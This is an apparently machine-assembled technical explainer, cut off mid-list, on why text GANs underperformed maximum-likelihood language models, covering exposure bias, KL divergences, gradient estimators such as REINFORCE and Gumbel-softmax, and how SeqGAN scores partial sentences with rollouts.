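# Adversarial training of text generators: why text GANs fell behind maximum likelihood, and what this suggests for red-team training

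## What is a text GAN, and what was it meant to fix?

A text GAN (generative adversarial network) is a neural network that learns to write text, wholly or partly, by being trained to fool a second network. The first network, the generator, produces sentences, and the second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from sentences people wrote. The discriminator's score serves as the generator's training signal. Researchers built most text GANs between 2016 and about 2020, after the same method had produced unusually sharp images. They hoped to improve on maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), then the standard way to train a language model and still the first stage of training for large language models. AI safety researchers have since used the two-network arrangement in red-team training, where one language model learns to write inputs that make another fail.

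### Training by maximum likelihood

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, units drawn from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. The probability of a whole text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ splits into one factor per token:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over sequences. A model that works this way is called autoregressive. It generates text by sampling one token at a time, each conditioned on all the tokens before it, until it samples an end marker.

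Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that real text becomes as probable as possible under the model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

In practice the model reads a real sentence and, at each position, the training step raises the probability of the token that actually came next. As Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, explains, this amounts to minimising a particular measure of distance between the data and the model, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

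$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log p_{\text{data}}(x) - \log p_{\text{model}}(x)\right]$$

The first term inside the brackets does not depend on the model, so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the likelihood. This is the forward KL, which has the data distribution on the left and averages only over real text. It heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something people do write, but penalizes probability on nonsense only indirectly, because that probability is then unavailable for real text.

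### Exposure bias and scheduled sampling

During training, the model predicts each token from a prefix of real text, but during generation it predicts each token from a prefix it wrote itself. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues called this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015).

Suppose a model trained on weather reports has written "Rain will spread from the" and then samples a second "the", a token to which it had given a tiny probability. No report in the training set contains "from the the", so the model hasn't learned what should follow. Its next token is close to a guess, and a bad guess makes the text even less like the training data. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio et al., 2015) describes the same process, in which an early mistake can take the model into states it never met in training,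 where it makes further mistakes. The risk of such a slip grows with length. If every token carries a 1% risk, the chance of at least one slip is 18% in a 20-token sentence and 63% in a 100-token paragraph.

Exposure bias arises only when the model is imperfect. If $p_{\text{model}}$ matched $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly, the prefixes it wrote would have the same distribution as real ones. The worry is therefore how fast the remaining errors grow, an empirical question that researchers later disputed.

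Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which feeds the model some of its own output during training. At each token, the model receives the real previous token with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise one that it sampled itself. Training starts at $\epsilon = 1$, which is ordinary maximum likelihood, and $\epsilon$ then falls along a preset curve. On MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the method raised BLEU-4 (a score for how many short word sequences a caption shares with human-written ones) from 28.8 to 30.6, and the team's entry won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. A model that always received its own samples scored only 11.2. Feeding in random words from the vocabulary instead of the model's samples gave 29.2, which suggests that some of the gain came from noise in general rather than from reducing exposure bias.

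But the method still takes each target token from the original sentence, whatever the model has written so far. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the training sentence is "I took a long walk". If the model has produced "I took a walk", the method trains it to predict "walk" again.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that this problem is systematic by analysing texts of two tokens. When the model's own sample replaces the first token, the second token still comes from a real pair, whose first token is not given to the model. The best prediction is then the overall frequency of second tokens, whatever the prefix. At $\epsilon = 0$, the objective reaches its minimum at $p_{\text{data}}(x_1)\,p_{\text{data}}(x_2)$, where the two positions are independent. If the data contain only "New York" and "Los Angeles", in equal numbers, a model that minimises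 this objective writes "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. Intermediate values of $\epsilon$ give a milder version of the same error.

Statisticians call such a procedure inconsistent, meaning that it would not reach the right answer even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. In the extreme case, it rewards a network that tracks its position in the sentence and ignores the words. Huszár speculated that it had done so well on captions because training stopped before it converged.

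### Huszár's argument about the judge

Huszár's own diagnosis was that exposure bias is a symptom and that the fault lies in the training objective. People evaluate a text generator by reading its samples. He assumed that a reader is put off by a sample to the degree that it is surprising, $-\log p_{\text{data}}(x)$, and that the reader has a good sense of what real text looks like. The average displeasure is then $-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{model}}} \log p_{\text{data}}(x)$, where the average now runs over the model's output. A generator could minimise this by repeating the single most probable text for ever, so Huszár added a term that rewards variety (the entropy of the model's output). The sum is the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped, the reverse KL:

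$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{model}} \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{model}}}\left[\log p_{\text{model}}(x) - \log p_{\text{data}}(x)\right]$$

A made-up example shows how much the two directions of the divergence can differ. Suppose real text is half weather and half sport, with gibberish one time in a thousand, and compare two flawed models. Lower divergence is better.

| | Weather | Sport | Gibberish | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
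|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | – | – |
| Broad model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Narrow model | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.68 |

The broad model produces gibberish one time in five, but it is far better than the narrow model by forward KL, which ranks models the same way likelihood does. Reverse KL favours the narrow model, even though that model produces almost nothing about sport. Forward KL is usually called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, a mode being a region where the data are dense. Huszár thought this explained why models trained by maximum likelihood produce strings that nobody would write. They spread probability widely enough to cover everything in the data, so some of it falls on strings that are absent from the data.

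Both divergences reach zero when the model equals the data, so they differ only in which errors they penalize most when the model cannot fit the data fully. Huszár's reverse KL includes a variety term, so it describes a judge who also cares about range. Someone who reads samples one at a time cannot notice that sport is missing, and would accept a generator that could produce only one good sentence.

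Still, other work supported the point that likelihood and sample quality need not improve together. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015), which dealt mainly with images, showed that average log-likelihood and the visual fidelity of samples are largely independent when the data are high-dimensional.

### The adversarial game

The reverse KL cannot be used as a training objective, as Huszár himself said, because it requires the true probability of any text the model might generate, and we have only a finite set of examples. Adversarial training gets around this by having a second network estimate the missing quantity.

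Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the original game. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample and outputs the probability that it is real. The generator $G$ turns random noise into samples. Written for text, with $p_{\text{model}}$ as the generator's distribution over sentences, the objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{model}}}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

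The discriminator is trained to make both terms large, so it should give high scores to real samples and low scores to generated ones. The generator can influence only the second term, which it lowers by producing samples that $D$ scores as real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. Training alternates between one or more updates to the discriminator and one to the generator. In practice, the generator usually maximises $\log D(x)$ on its own samples instead of minimising $\log(1 - D(x))$, because the latter goes flat when the discriminator confidently rejects all the generated samples, which can easily happen early in training.

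For a fixed generator the best discriminator has a simple form. At any given $x$, the objective is $p_{\text{data}}(x) \log D(x) + p_{\text{model}}(x) \log(1 - D(x))$, and setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{model}}(x)}$$

A score of 0.9 means the sample is nine times as probable under the data as under the model, so the generator should produce similar samples more often. A score of 0.1 means the reverse. When the two distributions match, the score is ½ everywhere and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

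Substituting $D^*$ into the objective shows that the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to constants. This is the average of the KL divergences from the data and from the model to an equal mixture of the two. Huszár showed that the Jensen–Shannon divergence belongs to a family running from the forward KL to the reverse KL, and that it behaves more like the reverse KL when the model is too simple to fit its data. This gave a theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to produce samples that people would like better.

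Adversarial training also seemed to remove exposure bias. A GAN generator learns from sequences it has sampled itself, so it trains under the same conditions in which it later generates text. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) reports that researchers proposed many text GANs for this reason.

Success with images encouraged work on text GANs. The 2014 GAN paper had claimed only that its small images were competitive with those of other methods. Within about a year, LAPGAN was generating high-resolution images in several stages, and DCGAN could produce convincing images of bedrooms in a single pass. Goodfellow's tutorial illustrates the appeal of GANs with the task of predicting the next video frame of a turning head. A network trained by squared error averages over the possible positions, which blurs the eyes and nearly erases the ears. Adding a GAN loss produces one sharp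 face. It was natural to hope for a similar improvement in text. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced an early and much-copied text GAN, cited exposure bias, Huszár's objection to scheduled sampling and the success with images.

By the time of his tutorial, Goodfellow no longer believed that the choice of divergence explained the sharp pictures. Other researchers had trained GANs to minimise an approximation of the forward KL, the maximum-likelihood objective, and those GANs still gave sharp samples from a small number of modes. This undercuts the most useful part of Huszár's account, because whatever made image GANs good might have been specific to the networks or approximations and might not carry over to text. Huszár had also warned that nobody knew how to run adversarial training on discrete data such as words, where sampling is not differentiable.

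### Mode collapse

The other warning sign was mode collapse, which Goodfellow and colleagues had described from the start as "the Helvetica scenario". The generator settles on a few outputs that score well and loses the variety of the data. An image generator may produce many views of the same dog, and a text generator might repeat one sentence pattern, even if every sentence is grammatical.

This can happen because the generator updates against the current discriminator, whereas in the ideal game it faces one that has already adapted fully to it. A fully adapted discriminator gives low scores to whatever the generator overproduces, so a narrow generator gains nothing. Against a fixed discriminator, however, the generator does best by producing only the highest-scoring output. The discriminator then learns to reject that output, the generator moves to another, and the cycle can continue indefinitely.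 Goodfellow's tutorial shows a generator cycling in this way on a toy problem with clustered data, producing one cluster at a time. He attributed the problem to a defect in the training procedure, since GANs often keep fewer modes than even the reverse KL would favour.

The proof that the game ends with the model's distribution equal to the data's assumes that training can adjust the distributions directly and without limits. That assumption does not hold for neural networks or finite samples. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a taxonomy of optimisation problems, still lists cycling and mode collapse among the limitations of GANs.

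### Temperature

Anyone with a trained language model can also trade variety for quality without a discriminator and without further training. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature $\alpha$ divides the logits first:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\alpha)}$$

At a temperature of $\alpha = 1$, the model samples from the distribution it learned. If that distribution gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $\alpha = 0.5$, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $\alpha = 2$. A low temperature avoids most of the improbable tokens that lead a sentence into nonsense, but it also makes the text more predictable. Raising the temperature brings the output closer to random, as *Training Language GANs from Scratch*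 (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) notes.

Lowering the temperature therefore makes a broad model somewhat narrower. A reader who looks only at single samples may well think the model has improved, and may think the same of a GAN that has lost half its range. To justify the added complexity of training against a discriminator, a text GAN would have to write better sentences than a maximum-likelihood model at the same level of variety.

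## Why is it hard to train a generator of words against a discriminator?

An image generator learns from a discriminator by backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a neural network. With text, backpropagation fails where the generator picks a word, and the known substitutes are either noisy or biased. The discriminator also usually gives each sentence a single score, and early in training nearly every sentence gets the same low score.

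### Where the chain rule stops

An image generator computes pixel values from random noise through a series of smooth functions. Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 0.40, and the discriminator's score would rise if the pixel were a little brighter. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial D}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor is the effect of the pixel on the score, and the second is the effect of the generator's parameters on the pixel. The training algorithm uses their product to change the parameters so that the pixel moves to, say, 0.41.

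A text generator also computes smooth quantities, the token probabilities, but it then samples one token. Networks represent that token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Changing this vector slightly doesn't give another word, and Yu and colleagues gave this as the main reason the image method makes little sense for text.

The second factor is also a problem. If the model sampled "dog" and we raise the logit of "cat" slightly, keeping the random numbers used for sampling fixed, the token is still "dog", so the derivative is zero. If we raise the logit far enough, the token jumps to "cat", and the derivative does not exist at the jump. The gradient that reaches the generator is therefore zero almost everywhere.

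Maximum likelihood avoids all this because the data supply every token, so training never has to sample one.

de Rosa and Papa (2022), in *A Survey on Text Generation using Generative Adversarial Networks*, sorted 35 papers from 2016 to 2020 by how they dealt with the problem. Some used reinforcement learning, some used a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax, and the rest changed the training objective.

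### The policy gradient

In the reinforcement-learning approach, the discriminator's score is a reward $R(x)$ and the generator's aim is to maximise the average reward of the texts it samples:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x p_\theta(x)\, R(x)$$

The sum runs over every possible text. Each text is discrete, but its probability changes smoothly with $\theta$, so $J$ does as well. During a generator update the discriminator stays fixed, and only $p_\theta$ depends on $\theta$. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$,

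$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_x R(x)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(x) = \sum_x p_\theta(x)\, R(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[R(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

This is the REINFORCE identity, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The first sum has too many terms to compute for real text, but the last expression is an average over the generator's own samples, so we can estimate it from a batch of samples. For an autoregressive model, $\log p_\theta(x)$ is a sum with one term per token, so the update raises the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to the reward.

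The gradient estimate doesn't use the discriminator's derivative, so it doesn't matter that the tokens are discrete. The estimate is also unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the exact gradient. However, it can take a very large number of samples for their average to get close to that value.

### Gumbel-softmax and soft tokens

The other main approach keeps backpropagation by using a continuous relaxation, which replaces the sampled token with a smooth mixture of tokens during training. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) bases its relaxation on an older sampling method, the Gumbel-max trick. For each token $i$, this method draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and computes the noise value $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$. It then chooses the token with the largest $\log p_i + g_i$, which selects each token with exactly its probability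 $p_i$.

All the randomness is now in the noise, which does not depend on $\theta$. Choosing the largest value is still a jump, so Jang and colleagues replaced it with a softmax:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\right)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a relaxation temperature. Unlike the sampling temperature $\alpha$, which changes how often the model chooses each token, $\tau$ only alters how close the vector comes to one-hot. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and noise values of 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3, the second token wins whatever the value of $\tau$. The relaxed sample is (0.35, 0.38, 0.27) at $\tau = 5$, (0.37, 0.54, 0.09) at $\tau = 1$ and (0.02, 0.98, 0.00) at $\tau = 0.1$.

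At a high $\tau$ the gradients are steady but biased, because they are computed for blurred tokens that the generator will never output. At a low $\tau$ the samples are nearly real tokens, but the vector changes abruptly when the winning token changes, so the gradients vary widely from sample to sample. Jang and colleagues started training at a high $\tau$ and gradually lowered it to a small value above zero.

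The tests used images of handwritten digits, and networks with 20 internal variables that each took one of ten values. In predicting the lower half of a digit from the upper half, Gumbel-softmax reached a loss of 59.0, against 73.1 for REINFORCE. The biased method did clearly better here, but a text generator makes a similar number of choices among thousands of words, and each choice affects the ones after it.

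In *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution*, Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016) used the relaxation to train a GAN on 5,000 arithmetic expressions of at most 12 characters, such as x + x − x/x. They lowered $\tau$ from 5 to 1 over the first half of training. Some samples came close to the training data, but many broke the grammar, for example by putting two operators side by side. They called the results a proof of concept.

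They also softened the real data, giving each correct character a probability of about 0.9 and then applying the same Gumbel noise. They did this to stabilise training, but it also reduces a problem peculiar to relaxations. Because real tokens are exactly one-hot and relaxed ones are not, a discriminator can separate real from generated text by checking whether each vector contains a 1, without learning anything about language. *TextKD-GAN* made this objection to several earlier systems, and *Learning to Repair Software Vulnerabilities with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes the same "trivial" discriminator, which looks at each token separately and ignores token order.

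In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) warned that such a discriminator gives the generator "meaningless gradients". They changed the objective by using a Wasserstein GAN, which replaces the discriminator with a critic that outputs an unrestricted number. Training widens the gap between the critic's average scores on real and generated samples, but limits how steeply the score can change as the input changes. The score then can't drop suddenly next to each one-hot vector. It has to slope up towards the real tokens, which gives the generator a direction to move in.

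With this objective, Gulrajani and colleagues trained a generator that wrote 32 characters at once and passed its softmax outputs directly to the critic. They could not get comparable results with the standard GAN objective. The output still contained misspelled words, as in "In the bankaway of smarling the". They attributed the misspellings to the model choosing each character independently, and said it was unclear whether the approach would scale beyond a toy model.

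### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator avoids showing the discriminator soft tokens at all. It computes the score from a real one-hot token and uses the smooth approximation only to compute the gradient. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) proposed it in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* for artificial neurons that output 0 or 1. Jang and colleagues combined it with Gumbel-softmax, so that $y$ is one-hot in the forward pass but keeps its smooth gradient in the backward pass.

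The discriminator can no longer distinguish the two kinds of text by their format, but the gradient is still biased. The gradient depends on how the score would change if "dog" became 99% "dog" and 1% "cat". If the score changed linearly between two tokens, a simple version of the estimator that uses the token probabilities for the backward pass would be correct on average. But a neural network's score is generally not linear, and this discriminator was never trained on mixtures, so nothing in its training makes its slope between two tokens match the difference between their scores.

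Whether the bias matters depends on the task. *MuProp* (2015) reported that the straight-through estimator works well in practice, but that an unbiased method with reduced variance significantly outperformed it on certain tasks. In Jang and colleagues' digit-completion test, the plain straight-through estimator did better than MuProp, with a loss of 61.8 compared with 63.0. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies the straight-through estimator to simulations of discrete reaction events and finds it effective there despite the bias.

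The record for text GANs is less encouraging. de Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried straight-through gradients with a Wasserstein loss and reported that this failed. They also failed with a generator that produced word embeddings (the continuous vectors that networks use to represent words) directly, and settled on REINFORCE. One project's failures may only mean that its settings were wrong, but the team also cited an earlier comparison in which methods that kept discrete tokens did better than relaxations.

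### Noise in the policy gradient

Consider a generator that writes a single token, chosen from three:

| Token | Probability | Discriminator score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The expected reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.53. With softmax probabilities, the derivative of $\log p_k$ with respect to logit $i$ is $1 - p_i$ if $k = i$ and $-p_i$ otherwise. The exact gradient on the first logit is therefore $p_1(R_1 - J)$ = 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.53) = 0.185. It is positive, so training should make token 1 more likely.

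REINFORCE has to estimate this gradient from samples. If the generator samples token 1, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If it samples token 2, the estimate is 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10, and for token 3 it is −0.05. The estimates average to the correct value, 0.185, but none of them is close to it, and the sign is wrong half the time. The variance is about 0.0705, so the standard deviation is about 0.27, which is larger than the gradient.

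The estimates for tokens 2 and 3 come out negative because their rewards, though low, are still positive. REINFORCE makes any sampled token with a positive reward more likely, which pushes token 1 down. A reward baseline fixes this by subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward, so that below-average tokens become less likely. It does not change the average gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_x p_\theta(x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

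With $b = 0.53$, the three possible estimates become 0.185, 0.165 and 0.215. All have the right sign, and the variance drops to 0.0003. Without a baseline, it would take about 235 samples to match the precision of one sample with this baseline.

But the first logit is an unusually good case, because token 1 has a probability of exactly one-half and the other two tokens score almost the same. The other logits benefit less or not at all:

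| | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Logit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.185 | −0.099 | −0.086 | 0 |
| Variance without baseline | 0.0705 | 0.0327 | 0.0106 | 0.1138 |
| Variance with baseline of 0.53 | 0.0003 | 0.0157 | 0.0203 | 0.0363 |

The variance nearly doubles for the third logit. Over all three logits, it falls by a factor of about three, which is useful but far less than 235.

The gradient estimate gets noisier as texts get longer. Suppose the generator writes 20 tokens, each an independent choice from the same three, and the discriminator's score for the text is the average of the 20 token scores. The estimate for the first token now uses a reward that depends mostly on the other 19. A baseline can subtract their average effect, but not their random variation from sample to sample. Even with the best constant baseline, the standard deviation of the estimate for the first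 logit is about 4.4 times the gradient, compared with 0.09 times in the one-token case. Reducing the error to a tenth of the gradient would take about 1,900 sampled texts, compared with a single sample before. Jang and colleagues note that the variance of this kind of estimator generally grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the sample.

A better baseline would depend on the text so far, because the expected score is higher after a promising opening than after a garbled one. Estimating this baseline requires a second model that predicts the discriminator's score from a partial text, and that model has to learn from the same noisy rewards.

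In a GAN, the rewards also change during training. Suppose the discriminator improves and halves the three tokens' scores to 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05. A baseline equal to the new expected reward, 0.265, would reduce the variance on the first logit to below 0.0001, but the old baseline of 0.53 gives a variance of 0.0176, the same as with no baseline. Averaging over several updates would normally cancel much of the noise, but the gradient itself has changed too, so the average includes out-of-date estimates.

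A common remedy is to use a moving average of recent rewards as the baseline, which lags somewhat behind changes in the discriminator. In de Masson d'Autume and colleagues' best models, the average kept only 8% of its previous value at each update on one dataset and 23% on the other. The choice evidently wasn't critical, since they got good results across the whole range of settings, though such low values would suit a discriminator that changes quickly. They found that the baseline helped on certain datasets, but relied mainly on large batches to reduce the noise.

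### One score for a whole sentence

Suppose the generator is untrained or barely trained, and each token it writes has an even chance of being acceptable. The probability that all the tokens in a 20-token text are acceptable is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. If the discriminator gives high scores only to texts with no errors, and training uses 512 samples per update, a high-scoring text will appear about once in 2,000 updates. The other samples all get nearly the same low score. Subtracting a baseline from these scores leaves values close to zero, and the remaining differences may have little to do with the quality of the text.

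This problem is called reward sparsity. A real discriminator can be less strict than the one in the example, and if it scored a text with 12 acceptable tokens above one with 8, the generator could learn from the difference. But the discriminator is trained to separate real text from generated text, not to rank bad texts. When all the generated texts are obviously wrong, it can separate them from real text almost perfectly by scoring them all near zero. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues concluded that a generator rewarded only for complete sentences would get no learning signal early in training.

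Even a useful score doesn't show which tokens are responsible for it, a problem known as credit assignment. Suppose the generator writes "The minister said on Tuesday that the budget would purple" and the score is well below the baseline. REINFORCE applies the same negative weight to all ten words, so "The minister said" becomes less likely along with "purple". These updates are right on average, because "The minister said" also appears in sentences that score well, and the penalties and rewards will balance out over enough samples. But that takes many samples, including some good ones, and the generator produces few good ones early in training.

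A partial sentence has no score of its own, since its value depends on how it ends. Yu and colleagues compared this to Go, where a player may give up something now to win later and only the final result counts. SeqGAN estimates the value of a partial sentence by completing it several times (rollouts) and averaging the scores. Some later models instead train the discriminator to score every partial sentence.

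Maximum likelihood has neither difficulty, although its gradient can be written in the same form. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues note that if the reward is the ratio $p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_\theta(x)$, REINFORCE gives the maximum-likelihood gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

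The left-hand side averages over the generator's samples. For a poor generator, the reward is close to zero for nearly all of them and enormous for a very few. The right-hand side, which maximum likelihood uses, averages over real text, where every sentence contributes and every token should become more likely. An adversarial generator has to learn from its own samples, which is also supposed to free it from exposure bias.

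### A discriminator that is too strong or too weak

In theory, a better discriminator gives the generator a more accurate objective, but Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) observed in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that in practice the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator improves. They trained the image generator DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs (passes through the data), froze it, and trained a new discriminator from scratch against it. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose images looked very good.

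Arjovsky and Bottou argue that real images and generated images each occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible images, and that the two surfaces barely overlap. A discriminator can then separate them perfectly with a constant output on each surface, so its gradient there is zero and backpropagation has no signal to pass to the generator. They proved that, with the original generator loss, the generator's gradient shrinks towards zero as the discriminator approaches this perfect one. The argument fits relaxed text closely, because the one-hot vectors of real text don't overlap with the mixtures the generator produces.

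The proof does not cover REINFORCE, which does not use the discriminator's slope. A softmax generator also gives every text some probability, so its possible outputs overlap with real text. But a similar failure occurs when the discriminator gives every output the same score. If the three tokens in the earlier example scored 0.0009, 0.0002 and 0.0001, the gradient would be a thousand times smaller, and a larger learning rate could compensate. If all three scored 0.0001, the expected gradient would be zero, so changing the learning rate would not help.

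A discriminator can also become too strong by memorising its training data. Finite sets of real and generated sentences rarely overlap, so a large enough network can learn to recognise each real one. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) shows that, for continuous data, the two training sets are disjoint with probability 1 even when the real and generated distributions are identical. Training on such sets pushes the discriminator to separate samples it should score as ½. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues saw this kind of overfitting on a small text collection, the Penn Treebank, and switched to larger ones.

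A discriminator that is too weak gives high scores to text with obvious faults, so the generator isn't trained to correct them. In de Masson d'Autume and colleagues' early experiments, the generator wrote too few short sentences and too few long ones. Their discriminator read the text word by word and could in theory have detected this, but it gave no useful signal about length until they added an explicit marker of each word's position to its input. An even weaker discriminator scores everything near ½, and the generator learns as little as it would if every score were zero.

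The discriminator therefore has to stay somewhat ahead of the generator throughout training. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried to arrange this by starting with a simple discriminator and later substituting a more complex one, and by updating the discriminator five times for each generator update, but neither method worked. They suspected that the right balance is hard to reach when one network has trained without the other. In their experience, the discriminator gave a good training signal as long as its scores for real and generated text were clearly different, even if its classifications were not nearly certain.

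Most text GANs avoided the worst of these problems by training the generator with maximum likelihood first, so that adversarial training began with a model that could already write. If each token has a 90% chance of being acceptable instead of 50%, about 12% of 20-token texts have no errors, so good examples turn up in every batch.

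## How does SeqGAN work?

SeqGAN trains a generator by policy gradient, using the discriminator's score as the reward. Its main addition is estimating a separate reward for each token by completing the sentence several times and averaging the scores. According to *Judge the Judges* (2019), an evaluation of models that write online reviews, SeqGAN was the first GAN to generate sequences of discrete tokens.

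### Writing as a series of decisions

Yu and colleagues treat text generation as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which an agent observes a state, chooses an action and later receives a reward. The state is the prefix $x_{1:t-1}$, the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token $x_t$, which is then added to the prefix. The policy, which gives each possible action a probability, is the generator's next-token distribution $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})$. The reward comes only when the text is complete, and it equals the discriminator's score, $D(x)$.

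This differs a little from the original GAN objective, in which the generator minimises $\log(1 - D(x))$. When $D(x)$ is small, $\log(1 - D(x))$ is close to $-D(x)$, so the two objectives are nearly equivalent for text the discriminator easily rejects. They differ more for convincing text. Raising $D(x)$ from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.1 to SeqGAN's reward but lowers $\log(1 - D(x))$ by 0.69.

The generator is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far. The discriminator is a convolutional network. For texts of 20 tokens, it slides 1,720 pattern detectors along the text, each covering 1 to 20 consecutive tokens, and keeps the strongest response from each. Further layers turn these responses into a single probability.

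### Scoring an unfinished sentence

The discriminator can judge only complete texts, so SeqGAN has to complete each prefix before scoring it. To estimate the value of token $x_t$, a copy of the generator called the rollout policy continues from $x_{1:t}$ to the end of the text $N$ times. The average score of the completed texts is the action value:

$$Q(x_{1:t-1}, x_t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{N} \displaystyle\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\left(x_{1:t}, \tilde{x}^{(n)}_{t+1:T}\right) & \text{if } t < T \\[2ex] D(x_{1:T}) & \text{if } t = T \end{cases}$$

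Here $\tilde{x}^{(n)}_{t+1:T}$ is the $n$-th sampled continuation. The last token needs no rollouts because the text is already complete.

The policy gradient then weights each token by its own action value:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} Q(x_{1:t-1}, x_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})\right]$$

Plain REINFORCE gives every token the same weight, $R(x)$. Replacing $R(x)$ with $Q$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the rollout policy matches the generator, because $Q$ estimates the average reward over everything that could follow $x_t$.

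Scoring each prefix by its completions improves credit assignment. Suppose the earlier sentence, in which the minister's budget "would purple", continues for another ten words. Completions might score 0.40 on average when the prefix ends in "would", but only 0.05 when it ends in "purple". "Would" then gets eight times the weight of "purple".

But Yu and colleagues' formula has no reward baseline, so the weight on "purple" is still positive and this update raises its probability. "Purple" becomes less likely only over many samples, as better words in the same position get larger increases.

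The missing baseline also limits how much rollouts can reduce noise. In the earlier example, a 20-token text's score is the average of 20 independent token scores. With a well-chosen baseline, 16 rollouts would reduce the standard deviation of the gradient estimate for the first logit from about 4.4 times the gradient to about 1.1 times. Without a baseline, the standard deviation is about 29 times the gradient with or without rollouts, because nearly all the noise comes from the average level of the reward.

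Rollouts also take a lot of computation. Suppose $T = 20$ and $N = 16$, the values that ChenChengKuan used in *SeqGAN_tensorflow* (2018), a reproduction of the synthetic experiment described below. Each of the first 19 tokens needs 16 rollouts, which makes 304 scores, and the finished text needs one more. For a single 20-token text, the rollouts generate 3,040 extra tokens. The number of scores grows roughly in proportion to the text's length, and the number of extra tokens roughly with its square, so a 40-token text would need 625 scores and 12,480 extra tokens. Yu and colleagues suggested that a simpler rollout policy could save time, but used a copy of the generator in their experiments.

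### The training loop

The full algorithm has two stages of pre-training, followed by a loop:

1. Train the generator by maximum likelihood on real text, and copy its weights to the rollout policy.
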